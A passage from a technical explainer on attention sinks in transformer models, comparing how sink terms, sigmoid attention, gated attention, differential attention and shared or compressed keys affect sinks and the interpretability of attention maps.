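where α is the sink's weight, s the length of its value vector, κ the typical length of the others, and γ the average dot product between the sink's vector and theirs. Take s = 0.5 and κ = 1. With a cosine of −0.2, γ is −0.1 and the output is shortest at α = 0.76, with a length of 0.41. But with vectors at right angles, γ is 0 and there is still a minimum below one, at α = 0.80 with a length of 0.45. A minimum below one is therefore compatible with suppression but isn't proof of it. The cosines and the shrinking experiment are the better evidence.

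### The same picture, different functions

Results from image models suggest that sinks don't all do the same thing. Fesser and colleagues examined DINOv2, a vision transformer that splits images into patches and has no left-to-right mask. Some of its sinks had value vectors less than a fifth as long as normal. Others, mostly in deeper layers, had value vectors of normal length and added nearly the same vector to every position. Fesser and colleagues call this broadcasting.

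Interventions confirmed the difference. Zeroing the short value vectors changed the model's final patch vectors very little, while removing the weight on those sinks was much more disruptive, as expected from the softmax arithmetic. For broadcasting sinks, zeroing the value vector had a substantial effect. Replacing it with the corresponding vector from another image had much less effect, so these sinks seem to broadcast largely the same information for every image. Even a sink that contributes a good deal may therefore reveal little about the particular input.

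A heat map shows the same bright column in both cases. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) also warns against a single explanation, because each component that produces the sink in GPT-2 is missing from some other model that still has sinks.

People who draw heat maps often leave out the first token so that the other weights are visible. This is reasonable as long as they don't rescale the remaining weights. Rescaling weights of 0.06 and 0.04 to 0.6 and 0.4 makes an idle head look as if it attends strongly to those tokens.

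### Weights that need not sum to one

If sinks exist because a head can't decline to read, the obvious remedy is to let it. Three designs do this in different ways. For three tokens with scores of 1, 0 and −1, they multiply the value vectors by:

| Design | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 1 |
| Softmax with a sink term of 2 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.36 |
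| Sigmoid | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 1.50 |
| Softmax with a head gate of 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

A learned sink term adds one number per head, b, to the softmax as if it were the score of an extra token. That token has no value vector, so its share of the weight simply vanishes. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that this is the same as multiplying ordinary softmax weights by a single factor:

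$$\frac{\exp(e_j)}{\exp(b) + \sum_m \exp(e_m)} = \frac{\exp(e_j)}{\sum_m \exp(e_m)} \times \sigma\!\left(\log \sum_m \exp(e_m) - b\right)$$

where σ is the logistic function. The ranking of tokens within a head stays the same, but the total now indicates how much the head is reading. Scores also gain an absolute meaning. Adding 5 to every score leaves ordinary softmax weights unchanged, while here it raises the total from 0.36 to 0.99.

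OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes such a term in every head of both open models, and *Heads of Security* (2026) confirms that gpt-oss doesn't rescale the remaining weights. Su and colleagues say that MiMo-V2-Flash, an open model from Xiaomi, also uses one.

The term hasn't eliminated sinks. Xiao and colleagues tested a fixed version, with b = 0, in a 160-million-parameter model. The model's perplexity was 29,214 without its first tokens and about 18 when it kept four of them, so it still depended on them heavily. Adding a learned placeholder token to the start of every training text worked better. Keeping only that token was enough, though it concentrated the sink in one known place instead of removing it.

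In gpt-oss, attention weight still accumulates on the first token, particularly in the middle layers. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) hypothesizes that heads still use the first token to add a constant vector to the output because the sink term has no value vector and can't do this. If this is right, it supports the view that a sink token's value vector has a function of its own.

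Sigmoid attention drops the comparison between tokens altogether. *Sigmoid Self-Attention has Lower Sample Complexity than Softmax Self-Attention* (2025) defines it by applying the logistic function to each score separately:

$$a_j = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-e_j)}$$

*Better Models, Faster Training* (2026), which uses this design in models of single-cell data, points out that each weight then depends on only one query and one key. A weight of 0.73 reflects only how well a token's key matches the query, so deleting another token from the layer's input leaves it at 0.73, whereas softmax would raise it. However, the weights are no longer shares of a fixed total. A token with a weight of 0.73 may be one of three such tokens or one of three hundred, and the output can lie far outside the range of the value vectors. Irrelevant tokens also need scores well below zero, because a thousand tokens with a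 score of 0 would have a total weight of 500.

### Gates on head outputs

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, keep the softmax and multiply the head's output by a gate between 0 and 1, which the layer computes from the vector at the current position. With one gate g per head and position, token j's contribution becomes

$$g(h,i) \; a(h,i,j) \; u(h,j)$$

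The table compares several versions, each tested in a 15-billion-parameter model trained on 400 billion tokens. It lists the average gate value, the average share of attention on the first token, and perplexity.

| Version | Average gate | Weight on first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | – | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| One gate per coordinate of each head's output | 0.116 | 4.8% | 5.761 |
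| One gate per head | 0.172 | 7.3% | 5.792 |
| Same gates for all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% | 5.801 |
| Gate on the value vectors | 0.221 | 29.7% | 5.820 |
| Gate that ignores the input | 0.335 | 36.4% | 5.917 |
| Gate that can't fall below 0.5 | 0.653 | 45.1% | 5.900 |

These results are the best evidence for the parking account. The sink nearly disappears only when each head has its own gate, the gate depends on the current position, and the gate can close almost completely. Those are the conditions under which a head can do nothing without a sink. When the gate must stay at least half open, the first token keeps almost all its attention weight. The results are also compatible with the explanation that sinks limit mixing, since a closed gate prevents mixing too.

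A gated model's heat maps look much cleaner but can be more misleading. In an ordinary model, an idle head is easy to spot because it puts a large weight on the sink. In a gated model, an idle head's weights still sum to one, but they may fall on real words. Suppose one head gives "dull" a weight of 0.7 with a gate of 0.02, and another gives it 0.2 with a gate of 0.8. The raw weights suggest that the first head matters more for "dull", but multiplying by the gates gives 0.014 for the first head and 0.16 for the second.

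Even this correction isn't exact for the version that performed best, which has a separate gate for each coordinate. For example, two tokens might each have a weight of 0.5, with value vectors of (1, 0) and (0, 1). Gates of 0.9 and 0.1 on the two coordinates turn their contributions into (0.45, 0) and (0, 0.05). The first token now adds nine times as much as the second to the head's output, even though their weights are equal and their value vectors are equally long. Multiplying the weights by a single gate can't reproduce this, so a reader has to apply the gates to the value vectors instead.

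Gates don't remove every kind of sink. In a vision transformer, Fesser and colleagues found that gating reduced the number of do-nothing sinks per image from 0.25 to 0.00 but raised the number of broadcasting sinks from 0.09 to 3.80. Adding a separate pathway for information shared by the whole image reduced the number of broadcasting sinks to 0.53. Qiu and colleagues' measure of first-token weight wouldn't detect a similar shift to other positions.

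The Qwen team at Alibaba, which ran the language-model experiments, later used gated attention in its open model Qwen3-Next.

### Differential attention

Differential attention computes two sets of softmax weights in each head, from separate queries and keys, and subtracts one from the other:

$$a_j = a^{(1)}_j - \lambda \, a^{(2)}_j$$

where λ is a learned number. The aim is to cancel weight that both sets put on the same irrelevant tokens, in the way that noise-cancelling headphones subtract background sound. For example, with λ = 0.8:

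| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Second set | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Difference | 0.10 | 0.22 | −0.12 | 0.20 |

Token 1 could be a sink. Both sets give it half their weight, but only 0.10 remains after the subtraction. A small difference can therefore mean either that neither set attended to a token or that both did. The differences always sum to 1 − λ rather than 1, so they aren't shares of a whole.

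In this design, both sets of weights multiply the same value vectors, so one number per token is exact, as with the two heads with factors of 1 and −1. The negative weight on token 3 means that the head subtracts that token's value vector. Token 3 doesn't necessarily count against the model's answer, because subtracting a value vector that lowers the answer's score raises that score.

### Shared and compressed keys and values

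Grouped-query attention saves memory without changing the softmax. Several heads share the same keys and values, but each head has its own queries. OpenAI's gpt-oss models have 64 query heads and eight key-value heads per layer, so eight query heads share each set of keys and values.

In grouped-query attention, each query's weights are still non-negative and sum to one, and sharing key-value heads doesn't remove sinks. Qiu and colleagues' ungated model had 32 query heads sharing four key-value heads, and the first token still received 46.7% of the attention weight.

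Sharing might seem to justify averaging the weights within a group, since all its heads multiply the same value vectors. But each head still has its own block of the output matrix:

$$u(h,j) = x_j W^V_{\text{group}} W^O_h$$

Two heads can therefore still add opposite vectors for the same token. This cannot happen in the time-series model with shared values, which averages the heads' weights before applying a common output matrix.

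Sharing affects identifiability because any change in the attention weights that leaves one head's output unchanged would also leave the output of any other head in its group unchanged if applied to that head's weights.

The gpt-oss models also alternate between layers that attend to the whole text and layers limited to a window of 128 tokens. In the windowed layers, the mask gives words outside the window a weight of zero, though they may still have an indirect influence. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* suggests that the windows explain why the weight on the sink at the first token rises and falls from one layer to the next, since windowed layers often can't reach that token.

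Latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in its V2 model and kept in V3, compresses each token's vector to a shorter one, c_j, and stores only that. Each head then computes its keys and values from c_j with its own matrices:

$$c_j = x_j W^D, \qquad v_{h,j} = c_j W^U_h, \qquad u(h,j) = x_j W^D W^U_h W^O_h$$

The contribution measures still apply if one uses these matrices to compute u(h,j), and a plain average of the heads' weights is no more accurate than in an ordinary layer. But no head can use information about a token that the compression discarded, no matter how much weight the head gives that token.

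### Tidier maps and faithfulness

Removing a sink makes it easier to see where else a model attends, but the remaining weights may be no better as explanations. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) gives an example from models that answer questions about images. Some image tokens act as sinks, and earlier researchers had treated the weight on them as misplaced. In the models with full attention, removing an image sink returned its weight to the text sink instead of moving it to the object the question asked about. The answers stayed nearly the same even though the attention map changed.

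The tested benefits of the newer designs mostly concern performance rather than explanation. Qiu and colleagues' gated model had lower perplexity, trained more stably and performed better with an extended context. On a long-text benchmark at 128,000 tokens, it scored 58.8, compared with 31.7 for the ungated model. Fewer sinks don't guarantee better performance. In Fesser and colleagues' comparison, the vision model with the fewest broadcasting sinks (0.04 per image) classified images with 54.9% accuracy, compared with 60.2% for the ordinary model.

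Yu and Ha (2026), in *Warranted Attention*, come closest to testing whether adjusted weights are more informative. Their gates apply to individual tokens or passages, not to a whole head, so that item j contributes

$$g_{ij} \, a_{ij} \, v_j$$

and the products of gates and weights can sum to less than one. On HotpotQA, where people have marked the passages that support each answer, the average gate was 0.89 for supporting passages and about 0.5 for distracting ones. The model hadn't learned the gates from those labels directly, so this is a real sign that they separate useful passages from useless ones. The gain in ranking the passages was small, from 0.911 to 0.914 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

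Agreement with human labels doesn't establish faithfulness. A faithfulness test would have to show that the product of gate and weight predicts the effect of removing a passage, and does so better than the weight alone. Yu and Ha did remove items, but their aim was to find out whether some contributions harmed the predictions.

No published erasure test appears to compare the attention weights of a sigmoid, gated or differential language model with those of an otherwise identical softmax model. Such a test would require training both models on the same data, multiplying gated weights by their gates, and deleting tokens from the text in order of the resulting scores. The newer designs might do better, because a head's total weight can reflect how much information it takes from the text, but they don't solve the problems caused by value vectors, opposed heads and mixing between positions.
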